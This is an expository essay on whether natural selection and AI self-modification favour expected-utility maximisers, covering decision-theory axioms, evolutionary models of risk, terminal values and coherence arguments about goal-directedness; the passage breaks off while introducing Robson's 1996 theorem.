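# Do Evolution and Self-Modification Select for Expected-Utility Maximisers?

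## What it means to maximise expected utility and to be selected

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and much of philosophy, of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. An agent that fits the theory behaves as though it gave every possible outcome a number, calculated the probability-weighted average for each option, and chose the option with the highest average. There are two arguments that agents will come to choose this way whether or not anyone intends it. The first is based on natural selection, since creatures that choose badly leave fewer descendants. The second, best known from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, is that AI systems that can rewrite their own programs could repair inconsistencies in their choices.

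A creature, or a program that copies itself, has two options. The safe option yields two offspring. The risky option depends on a fair coin and yields four offspring on heads and one on tails. The risky option averages 2.5 offspring, but half the time it yields fewer than the safe one. People who ask whether evolution produces expected-utility maximisers may be asking any of three questions, whose answers may differ: which option most of the population will choose after many generations, whether the survivors' choices will be consistent when the numbers change, and whether anything inside the survivors will compute averages.

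### Gambles and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A gamble, or lottery, is an option whose outcomes occur with stated probabilities. A sure thing counts as a gamble with one outcome of probability 1. A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome, and the expected utility of a gamble is the sum of those numbers, each weighted by the probability of its outcome. The coin flip above has an expected utility of ½·u(1) + ½·u(4).

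Why rank gambles by an average at all, and not by their worst outcome, say? The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave an answer in 1944 that starts from preferences and derives the numbers afterwards. Their theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets it out, rests on four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
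- *Transitivity*: if the agent ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then it ranks C at least as high as A.
- *Continuity*: if B falls between A and C in the ranking, there is some mixture of A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if the agent ranks B at least as high as A, that order survives when both have the same chance of being swapped for some third gamble C.

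An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that the agent always ranks gambles by the expected value of u. The theorem covers every probabilistic mixture of the outcomes, including mixtures that the agent will never meet. A single violation among these gambles means that no utility function over those outcomes will reproduce the agent's preferences.

Some people doubt continuity because they think that no chance of death, however small, is worth ten dollars. The usual reply is that the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note. Independence has been harder to defend. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known counterexample in the early 1950s. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, the safe option pays $2,400 on every ticket, while the risky option pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500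 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. The second choice is the same except that both options pay nothing on tickets 35 to 100. Many people choose the safe option in the first choice and the risky option in the second. No utility function permits both preferences, because the first requires 0.34·u($2,400) to exceed 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0), and the second requires the reverse.

Defenders of the theory sometimes answer that winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 is worse than simply winning nothing, because it brings regret. If the two are treated as different outcomes, the preferences fit a utility function again. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same move would rescue any violation, leaving a standard that no pattern of choice could fail. So the question of whether a creature maximises expected utility has a definite answer only once someone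 has specified what counts as an outcome, such as its food, its own offspring, or perhaps its offspring compared with everyone else's.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, but a squirrel storing nuts isn't given the probability of a long winter. In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the theory to such cases by replacing gambles with acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. Storing few nuts, for example, leads to thriving if the winter is short and starving if it is long. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy six axioms, there is a utility function and a unique set of probabilities such that the agent ranks acts by expected utility. The probabilities are inferred from the agent's choices. If it would rather bet on a short winter than a long one for the same prize, it treats the short winter as more likely. One of the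 six axioms closely resembles independence, so Allais's pattern violates Savage's theory as well.

### Linear, concave and logarithmic utility

The numbers in a utility function come from trade-offs. We can set u(1) = 0 and u(4) = 1, then vary the chance of getting four offspring instead of one until the creature is indifferent between that gamble and two offspring for certain. That chance is u(2), so if the creature is indifferent at one third, u(2) is one third. The two end values were arbitrary, so the theorem fixes u only up to a choice of scale and zero point, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Multiplying every utility by ten and adding three leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged, but squaring the utilities might change it, even if the outcomes stay in the same order. For the same reason, we cannot compare two agents' utilities to find out which agent cares more.

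The opening case comes out differently under different functions:

| Utility of x offspring | u(1) | u(2) | u(4) | Average for the coin flip | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: x | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | Coin flip |
| Logarithmic: log₂ x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Indifferent |
| More sharply curved: −1/x | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.625 | Two for certain |

An agent with linear utility is risk-neutral, meaning it considers only the expected number of offspring. With logarithmic utility, each doubling adds the same amount, so going from one offspring to two is worth as much as going from two to four. Compared with the safe option, the coin flip is equally likely to double or halve the number of offspring, so a logarithmic agent is indifferent between them. If heads gave three offspring instead of four, the linear agent would be indifferent and the logarithmic agent would choose the safe option.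 The logarithm has no finite value at zero, so a strictly logarithmic agent rejects any gamble that might leave no offspring, however small the chance, if another option avoids that risk. This violates the continuity axiom.

The logarithm and −1/x are both concave, meaning that each additional unit adds less utility than the one before. In expected utility theory, an agent is risk-averse, meaning that it prefers a sure amount to every gamble with that amount as its average, exactly when its utility function is concave. Risk aversion in this sense reveals little about motive, as the philosopher Samir Okasha illustrates with a story he retells in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* (2011). A professional gambler chooses one copy of a book over a coin flip between three copies and none. An economist calls the gambler risk-averse. The gambler objects that a second copy of the same book is useless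 and that fear of risk has nothing to do with the choice. On the orthodox view, this objection does not count against the economist's description, because a utility function only represents preferences and is not meant to explain them.

### Selection as the growth of types

Natural selection needs individuals that vary, offspring that resemble their parents, and differences in how many offspring the variants leave. Here, a type is a set of individuals that share a heritable way of choosing. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, describe selection as a race between types in which the fastest-growing type eventually makes up nearly all of the population, whatever the starting mixture.

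Two options from their paper show how quickly selection can act. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B reverses those probabilities. If individuals' outcomes are independent and the population is large, the type that always picks A multiplies by 5/3 each generation and the type that always picks B by 4/3. If the two types start in equal numbers, the A-choosers outnumber the B-choosers by about nine to one after ten generations and by about 87 to one after twenty. The B-choosers keep increasing in number, but their share of the population shrinks towards zero. The calculation is less simple when an event such as a drought strikes every member of a type at once. The same calculation works for programs, with copies in place of offspring.

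Selection of this kind acts on behaviour because behaviour affects the number of offspring. Two animals that make the same choices in the same circumstances, using the same energy and time, leave the same number of descendants on average, even if different brain processes produce those choices. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, observes that biologists usually explain behaviour directly by its evolutionary advantage, without invoking preferences. Okasha adopts the broad sense of "choice" used in behavioural ecology, which covers any behaviour that can vary, such as a plant germinating this year instead of next.

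### Three readings of the question

On its narrowest reading, the question is which attitude to risk spreads. It has to specify what is at risk, because the same animal can have different attitudes to risky food and risky offspring. Okasha considers a forager that can have five units of food for certain or an even chance of nine or one. Both options average five units. To illustrate, if the number of offspring equals the square root of the units of food, the safe option yields about 2.24 offspring and the risky one an average of 2. An animal that is risk-neutral about offspring should therefore be risk-averse about food. Robson and Robalino generalise this. When risks are independent across individuals, selection favours gambles over a resource according to their expected offspring, and the function that converts the resource into offspring serves as u. Models of how fast types grow, measurements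 of how reproduction depends on resources, and observations of the risks animals take all bear on this reading.

A broader reading asks whether selection makes an agent's choices fit some utility function, whatever its shape. This is a matter of consistency, and it can come apart from reproductive success. A creature that always preferred fewer offspring to more could satisfy all four axioms, with u(x) = −x, and its line would soon be gone. Equally, a creature could have a sensible aversion to risk in foraging and still choose as Allais's subjects did. (Omohundro's argument leans on this second reading, through the idea that inconsistent agents lose resources in trades they themselves accept.)

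The relevant evidence comes from tests of the axioms. If "preference" just means what the animal does, completeness is almost automatically satisfied, because the animal always does something, so tests of the other three axioms are more informative. On transitivity, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, found that male fruit flies ranked genetically distinct female lines in a linear order, and that choosing by this order let the males produce more offspring. This is very clear evidence of transitivity, though the choices involved no gambles.

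The evidence on gambles comes from monkeys. In *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom*, Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues (2021) trained four rhesus macaques to choose between pictures showing amounts of juice and the chances of getting them. For each middle reward, the researchers looked for a gamble between a better and a worse reward that the monkey would choose over the middle one half the time. They found such gambles for all four animals, as continuity requires. In *Risky choice*, Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022) gave three macaques versions of Allais's problem. The monkeys seldom reversed a preference outright. But how often they chose one option over the other changed substantially when the researchers altered both options in the same way, which violates independence. A model in which the animals distort probabilities fit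 their choices better than expected utility did.

The theorem needs all four axioms, so satisfying continuity does not make up for violating independence. The macaques come close to maximising expected utility but fall short. I am not sure how much this reflects natural selection, because the animals were choosing sips of juice after thousands of training trials.

On the remaining reading, the question is whether agents come to contain a utility function, as opposed to behaving as if they had one. Robson and Robalino distinguish "representational" utility, an analyst's device for describing choices, from "substantive" utility, a quantity that neural activity encodes and that drives the choices. Behaviour alone rarely shows which is present. An agent following a list of instructions, one for each pair of options, could satisfy every axiom without storing any utilities. Rules of thumb can also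 come close to the optimum. Robson cites an experiment in which great tits chose between two sources of food with unknown success rates and came within 5 per cent of the best possible return, although the exact solution to such problems is often very complex. *Irrational choice and the value of information* accepts critics' frequent objection that animals cannot do the necessary sums as a fair point about the processes controlling behaviour, but considers it irrelevant to models of what selection produces.

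Selection might produce an actual utility function for three reasons. First, a utility function can be simpler than a list of instructions. With 100 foods, the list needs an entry for each of 4,950 pairs, whereas a utility function needs 100 numbers and a way of comparing them. Robson shows that the utility function is simpler once there are enough options. Second, a lifetime is too short to learn what leads to offspring. Suppose an individual tries options A and B again, once each, then commits to whichever gave more offspring, tossing a coin if they tie. It settles on the worse option a third of the time. An inborn preference for A, which draws on the experience of many generations of ancestors, avoids this mistake. Third, when local conditions are too new for selection to have fixed a response, an individual that inherits a valuation of food or safety can still work out how to get them.

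Direct evidence has to come from inside the agent, either from recordings of an animal's neurons or from a program's code and internal activity. Robson and Robalino rely on an experiment by Stauffer, Lak and Schultz, who worked out the utility of juice for two monkeys from their choices among gambles, then recorded from dopamine neurons while the monkeys received unexpected amounts of juice. The firing rates followed much the same curve as the utilities. This is good evidence that something like a utility scale for juice exists in a monkey's brain. It is weaker evidence that the scale drives choice, because researchers still dispute whether dopamine serves learning or wanting. The experiment also covered only one kind of reward.

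Even an agent that contains a utility function may choose inconsistently. In a model that Robson and Robalino present, the brain can tell only which of several intervals a reward falls into, and it guesses when two rewards share an interval. With nine well-placed boundaries, the agent picks the smaller reward 5 per cent of the time. The best positions for the boundaries depend on which rewards are common, so they shift as circumstances change, and the agent may later be unable to distinguish two rewards that it could once tell apart.

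## Terminal values and the valuation of whole outcomes

A utility function has to be a function of something, but expected utility theory doesn't specify what. The neurons in the monkey experiments tracked amounts of juice, and an economist's model of a saver might use money. The theory restricts how an agent ranks gambles but leaves open what the agent wants. So even if natural selection favours expected-utility maximisers, it doesn't follow that evolved agents want descendants.

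### Values, outcomes and gambles

An agent's terminal values are the features of the world it cares about for their own sake. Suppose a forager values food and dislikes injury. Its utility function, u, assigns one number to a whole outcome, such as eight units of food and a torn ear. If each unit of food counts as one and a torn ear as minus five, u is 3. A hardier forager with the same terminal values might count the torn ear as minus two, which makes u 6. A further rule, U, ranks gambles, such as an even chance of this outcome or of going home hungry and unhurt.

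The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require U to rank gambles by their average u. They also require a consistent ranking of outcomes, but any consistent ranking will do. An agent can satisfy them whether it values grandchildren or the number of red pebbles in a particular cave.

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sketches a decision system that separates terminal values from instrumental ones. It has a list of actions, a list of outcomes, a utility for each outcome, and the probability of each outcome given each action. In his example, your sister has pneumonia. She survives with probability 0.9 if you give her penicillin and 0.3 if you don't. If her survival has utility 1 and her death 0, the two actions have expected utilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The utility function doesn't include penicillin, whose value is instrumental because it depends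 entirely on what you believe penicillin does. If you came to believe that it causes pneumonia, you would withhold it without any change in your terminal values.

A terminal value can be outweighed. You value your sister's life for its own sake, but you would not save her if doing so would destroy the Earth. The outcome of saving her would be her recovery followed by the end of the world, and u assigns a single utility to that whole sequence.

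In this scheme, outcomes have utility and actions have expected utility. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who claims that everyone is selfish. When told of a mother who died pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that she must have wanted the feeling of importance that came with the decision. The philosopher mistakes the high expected utility of her action for her goal, which was for her son to live. People make a similar mistake about evolution when they conclude that an animal wants many descendants because its behaviour leaves many descendants.

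### Goetz's puzzle about averaging

The function u is easy to misread because it combines the agent's terminal values and its curvature determines which risks the agent accepts. The resulting overall ranking of outcomes and gambles is the agent's aggregate valuation. A long exchange on the forum LessWrong shows how hard it is to separate the agent's terminal values from its attitude to risk once u has combined them. The exchange began with Phil Goetz's post *Average utilitarianism must be correct?* (2009), whose title refers to the view that the best society is the one with the highest average welfare.

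Goetz drew an analogy between expected-utility maximisation and average utilitarianism. An expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between a certain outcome with u = 5 and an even chance of u = 10 or u = 0. If we picture the possible futures as a population of future selves, the agent does not mind how unequally utility is spread among them. An average utilitarian is likewise indifferent to how utility is spread among actual people. Goetz inferred that if averaging is right across possible selves, it is probably right across people too, and equality has no value in itself. Goetz concluded that we should either become average utilitarians or stop defining rationality as the maximisation of expected utility.

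Several commenters replied that u already includes any diminishing returns the agent cares about, so if you prefer the sure 5, the original numbers were not your utilities. One commenter suggested replacing u with ln(u + 1). On that scale the gamble averages about 1.20 and the sure thing is worth about 1.79, so the agent takes the sure thing and still maximises an expected value. Goetz answered that the new function is then the utility function, and that the agent is indifferent to how *that* quantity is spread across its futures. This is true by construction and involves no ethical judgement about equality, because the agent's choices among gambles determine its utilities.

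The puzzle is more substantial if something like wellbeing can be measured without asking anyone about gambles, as it may be. The question is then whether it is rational to be cautious about wellbeing itself. A commenter reported that Allais thought any attitude to risk over such a quantity should be allowed, and that the philosopher John Broome finds this very plausible. The theorem doesn't settle the question, because it contains no such quantity.

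The step from future selves to other people also depends on the independence axiom. Suppose someone ranks societies by how small the gap is between the best-off and the worst-off. A society of two people with welfare 5 and 5 then ranks above one with welfare 1 and 3. Add a third person with welfare 1 to each society, and the gaps become 4 and 2, so the order reverses. Independence, applied to people instead of probabilities, forbids this reversal. The commenter Wei Dai pointed out that it therefore rules out a concern for equality from the start. Another commenter, gjm, suspected that the axiom similarly rules out a preference for less variable prospects in the original theorem, though that preference is not obviously irrational. Goetz agreed with both and kept the dilemma. But someone can reasonably accept independence for gambles and reject it for societies, because only one of the possible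 futures will happen, whereas the people in a society all exist together.

Goetz also gave an example that doesn't involve future selves. Betty and Veronica live in a nursing home, and you have one balloon to give away each day. Veronica likes balloons slightly more, and neither woman remembers who got the last one. If each day's balloon is a separate outcome, giving Betty the balloon on a random one day in five lowers the average utility, so Veronica gets every balloon. Another commenter replied that the outcome could be the whole series of days, which can again change the verdict. If u is the product of the two women's totals over ten days, for instance, five balloons each scores 25 and ten for Veronica scores 0, so a schedule that gives each woman five maximises expected utility.

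A biologist who sees a forager refuse a risky meal cannot tell from the refusal what the animal values. An animal that valued only its offspring might refuse the same meal, as in Okasha's example.

### Two creatures in one forest

Suppose two kinds of creature live in the same forest. The breeder values only offspring. The epicure values food, mating and survival, but not offspring. Each unit of food adds 0.1 to a creature's expected number of offspring, each mating adds 0.5, and surviving to the next season adds 2. The breeder knows these rates. The epicure's utility function assigns 1 to each unit of food, 5 to each mating and 20 to survival.

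| Place | Food | Matings | Chance of survival | Breeder's expected utility | Epicure's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thicket | 10 | 1 | 90% | 3.3 | 33 |
| Clearing | 16 | 1 | 50% | 3.1 | 31 |
| Resort (new) | 12 | 3, with contraception | 95% | 3.1 | 46 |

Both creatures choose the thicket over the clearing. They also agree about every other gamble in the forest, because the epicure's expected utility is always ten times the breeder's. If their brains use the same amount of energy, selection cannot favour one over the other.

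Then the resort opens, and the matings there produce no offspring. The breeder stays in the thicket, but the epicure moves to the resort and leaves about 6 per cent fewer offspring as a result. The epicure need not have made a mistake, since it may know exactly how contraception works and not care. Both creatures maximise expected utility before and after the resort opens.

Yudkowsky argues that the breeder would still eat, even though it places no terminal value on food, because it wants offspring and knows it must eat to have them. People likewise open car doors to get out of their cars without placing terminal value on opening them. The breeder's weakness is that it has to know the rates at which food, mating and survival turn into offspring. The epicure can choose just as well without knowing these rates, as long as the forest stays the same.

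### Why selection would put food into the utility function

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, base their theory on this kind of ignorance. They ask why human utility is not simply the number of offspring, adjusted for quality. Birth rates fell as incomes rose, which they cite as evidence that utility is not just this number.

Their model treats selection as a designer, Nature, which picks a utility function to maximise the individual's expected offspring. They intend this as a metaphor for a long process of trial and error that they do not model. Nature sets the utility function first, using information about whatever stayed constant over evolutionary time, such as the energy in fatty food. The individual then has local information, such as where the prey is today, and takes the action with the highest expected utility given only that information.

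If the individual also had Nature's information, a utility function that depended only on offspring would work perfectly. A utility function that varied with every detail of local circumstances would also work perfectly, by assigning 1 to the best action in each situation and 0 to everything else, but it would make the individual an automaton. Rayo and Robson find both unrealistic for humans. Nobody is born knowing that a mate's immune system affects their children's health, though mates with compatible immune systems do appear to smell good. The automaton would need an immense list of fixed responses.

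The remaining option is for the utility function to reflect Nature's information while the individual reasons from its own. Rayo and Robson prove that, under some conditions on how actions affect offspring, such a function can lead the individual to the action that is best given both sets of information. One function that does this is offspring plus a term for the action itself. They also show that using offspring alone as the utility function generally doesn't lead to the best action.

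In their simplest example, with some numbers added, an animal has to decide how much fat to store, and its fitness falls with the square of its error. Ancestral experience points to 10 units, the animal's own reading of the season points to 16, and the ancestral evidence is twice as precise. Weighting each by its precision gives a best estimate of (2 × 10 + 16)/3 = 12. An animal that cares only about offspring and knows only its own evidence will store 16. If it also dislikes departing from 10, and this dislike contributes −2(x − 10)² to its utility when it stores x units, then its expected utility, apart from a constant, is −(x − 16)² − 2(x − 10)², which is highest at x = 12. Judged by its own evidence alone, the animal is giving up offspring to satisfy a taste, but storing 12 is the best it can do for its offspring given all the evidence.

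In general the strength of the taste is λ/(1 − λ), where λ is Nature's share of the total precision. The animal values offspring alone if ancestral experience is uninformative, and the taste alone determines its choices if local evidence is uninformative. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hiker on Baffin Island who worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall. An inherited fear of polar bears works well because people seldom have a good reason to approach one. They often have good reasons to cross a river, but those reasons depend on the particular place.

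The hiker is an anecdote, and the proof assumes that selection finds the best function. The exact split between offspring and taste also depends partly on how the utility function is written, because offspring depend on the action, so the same preferences can be expressed without a separate term for offspring. The more robust result is that an agent that doesn't know what its ancestors' survival depended on does better if its utility is not simply its number of offspring.

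Robson's *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001) derives a utility for resources from how animals learn. In a bandit problem, an individual chooses repeatedly among options whose payoffs follow unknown probabilities. Robson shows that an individual with a utility function based on expected offspring can adapt quickly to any such probabilities, using a simple rule of thumb and no beliefs about the odds. Suppose again that the number of offspring is the square root of the units of food. One patch always yields 4 units, and another yields 0 or 9 with equal chance. An animal that keeps a running average of food will settle on the second patch, which averages 4.5 units but only 1.5 offspring, while one that averages the square roots will settle on the first, which gives 2 offspring.

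Robson also proves a converse: any rule that does best for *all* probability distributions must behave as if it contained this same utility function. The range of distributions matters because many different functions would lead to the same choices in a narrow range of environments, and fewer would in a wider one. But the result concerns only the function implicit in behaviour, so it could hold for an animal that has never represented offspring.

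*Thou Art Godshatter* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives a more historical explanation for the same pattern. Long before any animal could reason about distant consequences, brains learned from rewards that soon followed behaviour, such as the taste of sugar, and that were only loosely connected to reproduction. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get these rewards. Natural selection works by small changes, so it could not quickly replace them all with an explicit concern for genetic fitness, which would have meant rebuilding the brain around a concept that nobody had until recently.

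The two accounts disagree about whether a single goal would have been better. Yudkowsky thinks a competent engineer would have installed one, along with facts about what usually leads to offspring. Rayo and Robson would say that this assumes the problem away, because tastes evolved to make up for the lack of those facts.

In *On Evolved Values*, the economist Robin Hanson notes that selection shapes beliefs and values only in combination. Suppose fleeing from a rustle in the grass costs one unit of fitness and being caught by a predator costs 100. A creature that knows the odds and weighs both costs accurately will flee when the chance of a predator exceeds 1 per cent. A second creature minds being caught only a tenth as much, but believes a predator is ten times as likely as it really is, so it flees at the same point. Hanson therefore predicts that evolved beliefs and values together should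 produce roughly the same behaviour as accurate beliefs plus a desire for many descendants relative to rivals, but only in the environments where selection took place. If the second creature learned the true odds, it would not flee until the chance of a predator exceeded 10 per cent.

Hanson predicts that, with enough further evolution, our biological or artificial descendants will know directly that they value having descendants. He argues that a simple, abstract goal should guide planning in varied environments better than a mess of habits. Hanson thinks only stopping evolution would prevent this, but he later added to the post that some equilibria might favour other values as well.

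Rayo and Robson's model suggests when this could happen. Offspring alone is an adequate utility function for an individual that has Nature's information as well as its own, and a scientifically advanced species might acquire most of that information. Until then, an agent that valued only offspring would lose to one with well-chosen tastes. Hanson's prediction rests on assumptions about knowledge and changing environments. The axioms of expected utility theory do not support it, since the epicure and the breeder both satisfy them.

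### When every behaviour maximises something

The reply about the balloons worked by enlarging the outcome, as the appeal to regret did in Allais's problem. Nothing in the theorem prevents us from going further and letting u range over entire histories, including everything the agent does. Then any behaviour whatever maximises expected utility. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the problem with a creature that lies twitching on the ground. Let u be 1 if the creature does exactly what it in fact does in each situation, and 0 otherwise. Every twitch is now optimal. (Rayo and Robson's automaton has a utility function of the same kind.)

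The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this observation to argue against the idea that consistency makes advanced AI systems pursue goals. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), summarises Shah's argument as follows. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not imply goal-directed behaviour. The argument is valid, and it applies equally to natural selection, since if every possible creature maximises expected utility, selection cannot favour maximisers over non-maximisers.

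Grace accepts the premises but questions how much they show. Every behaviour fits some utility function, but that does not make every behaviour equally likely. An agent's behaviour may also fit some utility function without fitting the preferences that produce it. In Grace's example, a software assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. An observer could suppose that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence. But if the preferences that produce its choices are for better memberships and more money, it has ended up paying $6 for a worse membership than the one it first had for $5.

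This answers the objection for agents whose preferences we can identify separately from their behaviour. Grace concedes that it may not apply to a creature with nothing like preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways. A seed that germinates this year or next has no inner motives that we could compare with its behaviour, so the claim about selection must get its content from something else.

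Expected-utility theory can rule out some behaviour if we restrict what counts as an outcome. We have to specify the outcomes in advance, such as units of food or number of offspring, leave the agent's own actions out of their description, and require the same utility function u in every situation. A creature then violates the theory if it trades one food for a second, the second for a third and the third for the first, strictly preferring each new food. It also violates the theory if it chooses among gambles over food the way Allais's subjects chose among tickets. The claim that "selection favours expected-utility maximisers" then means that one function over those outcomes fits the survivors' choices across the gambles they face, which could be false.

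Whether an agent counts as an expected-utility maximiser still depends on how outcomes are described. When two meals lead to the same chances of offspring, the epicure strictly prefers the better meal. No utility function of offspring alone allows that preference, so the epicure is an expected-utility maximiser over food, mating and survival but not over offspring. Too narrow a description of outcomes would also rule out someone who shares out balloons fairly as an expected-utility maximiser.

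MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use a restriction of this kind to measure goal-directedness. They pick a target, such as whether a mouse gets a piece of cheese, and calculate how much better we can predict the mouse's moves by assuming that it pursues some utility function over the target than by guessing at random. In their example, the cheese is on the left or the right. A mouse that goes towards it 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, one that always does so scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. If the target includes the mouse's own moves, any mouse with a fixed response to each situation can get the top score, whatever those responses are. They therefore leave actions out of the target, and mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative.

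A target that the agent cannot influence causes a different problem. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) warns that under a loose behavioural definition, any agent would be goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence, so even a stone might count as craving cheese. MacDermott and colleagues' measure scores such cases as zero.

Even with well-chosen outcomes, behaviour in a single environment may not reveal terminal values. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices affect a target only through certain intermediate variables, the agent scores at least as high for pursuing those variables as for pursuing the target. In the forest, a creature's choices affect its offspring only through food, mating and survival. The breeder values none of these for its own sake, but it would look at least as devoted to them as to its offspring. MacDermott and colleagues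 suggest that true goals might be distinguished from spurious ones by testing which still predict behaviour when circumstances change, as the breeder's and the epicure's circumstances did when the resort opened.

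## How selection ranks gambles over offspring

An animal's lineage grows or shrinks with the number of offspring its choices produce, so we can work out which gambles over offspring will spread without knowing what the animal values.

In a hypothetical population with two types, members of the safe type always have 2 offspring, while members of the gambling type have an even chance of having 1 or, on average, 3.6. Individuals live for one generation, reproduce asexually and pass on their way of choosing unchanged. The gamble has the higher average, 2.3, but how the gamblers fare also depends on whether they win and lose separately or all together, and an individual's odds are the same in both cases.

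### Independent risk

Suppose each gambler tosses its own coin. In a group of ten, three or fewer win in about 17 per cent of generations, and the group then averages fewer than 2 offspring each. With a hundred gamblers, the chance of an average below 2 is about 1 per cent, and with ten thousand it is negligible. In a large population, very nearly half the gamblers win every time, so the type multiplies by ½ × 1 + ½ × 3.6 = 2.3 in each generation. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) shows that a large type's growth is then not random, even though each member's number of offspring is.

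If the two types start in equal numbers, after 100 generations there are (2.3/2)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.17 million, gamblers for every safe player. This ratio depends on the mean number of offspring and not on the spread, so a gamble between 0 and 4.6 offspring with the same mean would give the same ratio. Selection in a large population that faces only independent risk therefore favours risk neutrality about offspring.

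Small populations are different, because luck doesn't fully average out. In *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation*, Hintze, Olson and colleagues (2013) simulated the evolution of agents facing gambles with equal average payoffs. Risk aversion evolved only in populations of fewer than about 1,000, or in larger ones split into groups of about 150. This shows that selection in a small population can favour the safer of two gambles with equal averages, but not that agents would evolve to refuse a gamble whose average is 15 per cent higher, as it is here.

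### Shared risk

Now suppose one coin flip each year sets the outcome for all gamblers. In a good year every gambler has 3.6 offspring, and in a bad year every gambler has 1. Over many generations about half the years are good. A good year and a bad year together multiply the gamblers by 3.6 × 1 = 3.6, while the safe type multiplies by 2 × 2 = 4. The gamblers' growth factor per generation is the geometric mean of 1 and 3.6, which is √3.6, or about 1.90, compared with 2 for the safe type. After 100 generations, 50 of them good, there are about 194 safe players for every gambler.

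Independent luck averages out within a generation because the offspring of winners and losers add up. With shared luck, all the gamblers win or lose together, and the results of successive years multiply. A bad year leaves them with half as many offspring as the safe type, so they would need twice as many in a good year, 4 instead of 3.6, to match the safe type in the long run. Logarithmic utility ranks the options the same way, as it did for these numbers earlier.

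The *expected* number of gamblers has not changed. After 100 generations it is still about 1.17 million times the number of safe players. But more than nine tenths of that expectation comes from histories with over 70 good years, which together have a probability of about 1 in 62,000. The gamblers are actually ahead after 100 generations with a probability of about 18 per cent, and after 1,000 generations with a probability of about 0.4 per cent. (What this implies over very long horizons is a matter of dispute.)

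Lewontin and Cohen (1969), in *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment*, drew biologists' attention to this gap between expected and typical growth. They considered a population whose growth factor varies randomly, without correlation between generations. The logarithm of its size follows a normal distribution, and its expected size can grow without limit even as its extinction becomes almost certain. In one example, the population multiplies by 1.1 with probability 0.9 and by 0.3 with probability 0.1. Its expected size grows by 2 per cent a year, but its typical size shrinks by about 3.4 per cent.

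### Both kinds of risk together

Most real risks are partly shared. A dry year makes failure more likely for every member of a type, but some still do well. Let s stand for the state of the environment in a given generation, and m(s) for the type's mean number of offspring in that state. In a large population the independent luck averages out within the generation, so the type multiplies by m(s). After T generations it has multiplied by

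m(s₁) × m(s₂) × … × m(s_T).

The logarithm of this product, divided by T, is the average of log m(s) over the T years. If the states are independent draws from one distribution, this average approaches the expected value E[log m(s)] as T grows. The type with the highest E[log m(s)] eventually makes up nearly all of the population, and its long-run growth rate is exp(E[log m(s)]).

The two earlier cases follow from this formula. With purely independent risk, m(s) is 2.3 in every state, so the long-run growth rate is 2.3. With purely shared risk, m(s) is either 1 or 3.6, and averaging the logarithms gives the geometric mean.

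The table below shows the cases between them. In every row, half the years are good, and each gambler has an even chance of 1 or 3.6 offspring overall. The rows differ only in how much a good year improves the chance of winning.

| Chance of winning (good year / bad year) | Mean offspring (good year / bad year) | Long-run growth rate | After 100 generations, 50 of them good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 2.30 / 2.30 | 2.30 | 1.17 million gamblers per safe player |
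| 75% / 25% | 2.95 / 1.65 | 2.21 | 18,000 gamblers per safe player |
| 90% / 10% | 3.34 / 1.26 | 2.05 | 13 gamblers per safe player |
| 100% / 0% | 3.60 / 1.00 | 1.90 | 194 safe players per gambler |

The gamblers lose only if their chance of winning in a good year exceeds about 94 per cent. The risk must therefore be very largely shared before it reverses the outcome in this example, though a gamble with a smaller advantage in average offspring would lose with less sharing. Spreading out also helps the gamblers. If they divided evenly between two valleys in each generation, and each valley had its own independent coin, their long-run growth rate would be about 2.09, enough to beat the safe type.

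Forecasts help even more. Robson and Robalino show that a type whose members can observe the state before choosing will outgrow types that always take the same gamble. Such a type maximises its expected offspring given the state. In the fully shared case, it would gamble before good years and play safe before bad ones, giving a long-run growth rate of √(3.6 × 2), or about 2.68. The caution that selection favours therefore applies to shared risks that individuals cannot foresee.

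### Robson's theorem

Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, used these growth calculations to derive a result about preferences. Each type in the model takes a particular gamble over commodities, such as food. A bundle of commodities, x, leads to the same expected number of offspring, ψ(x), for every type.

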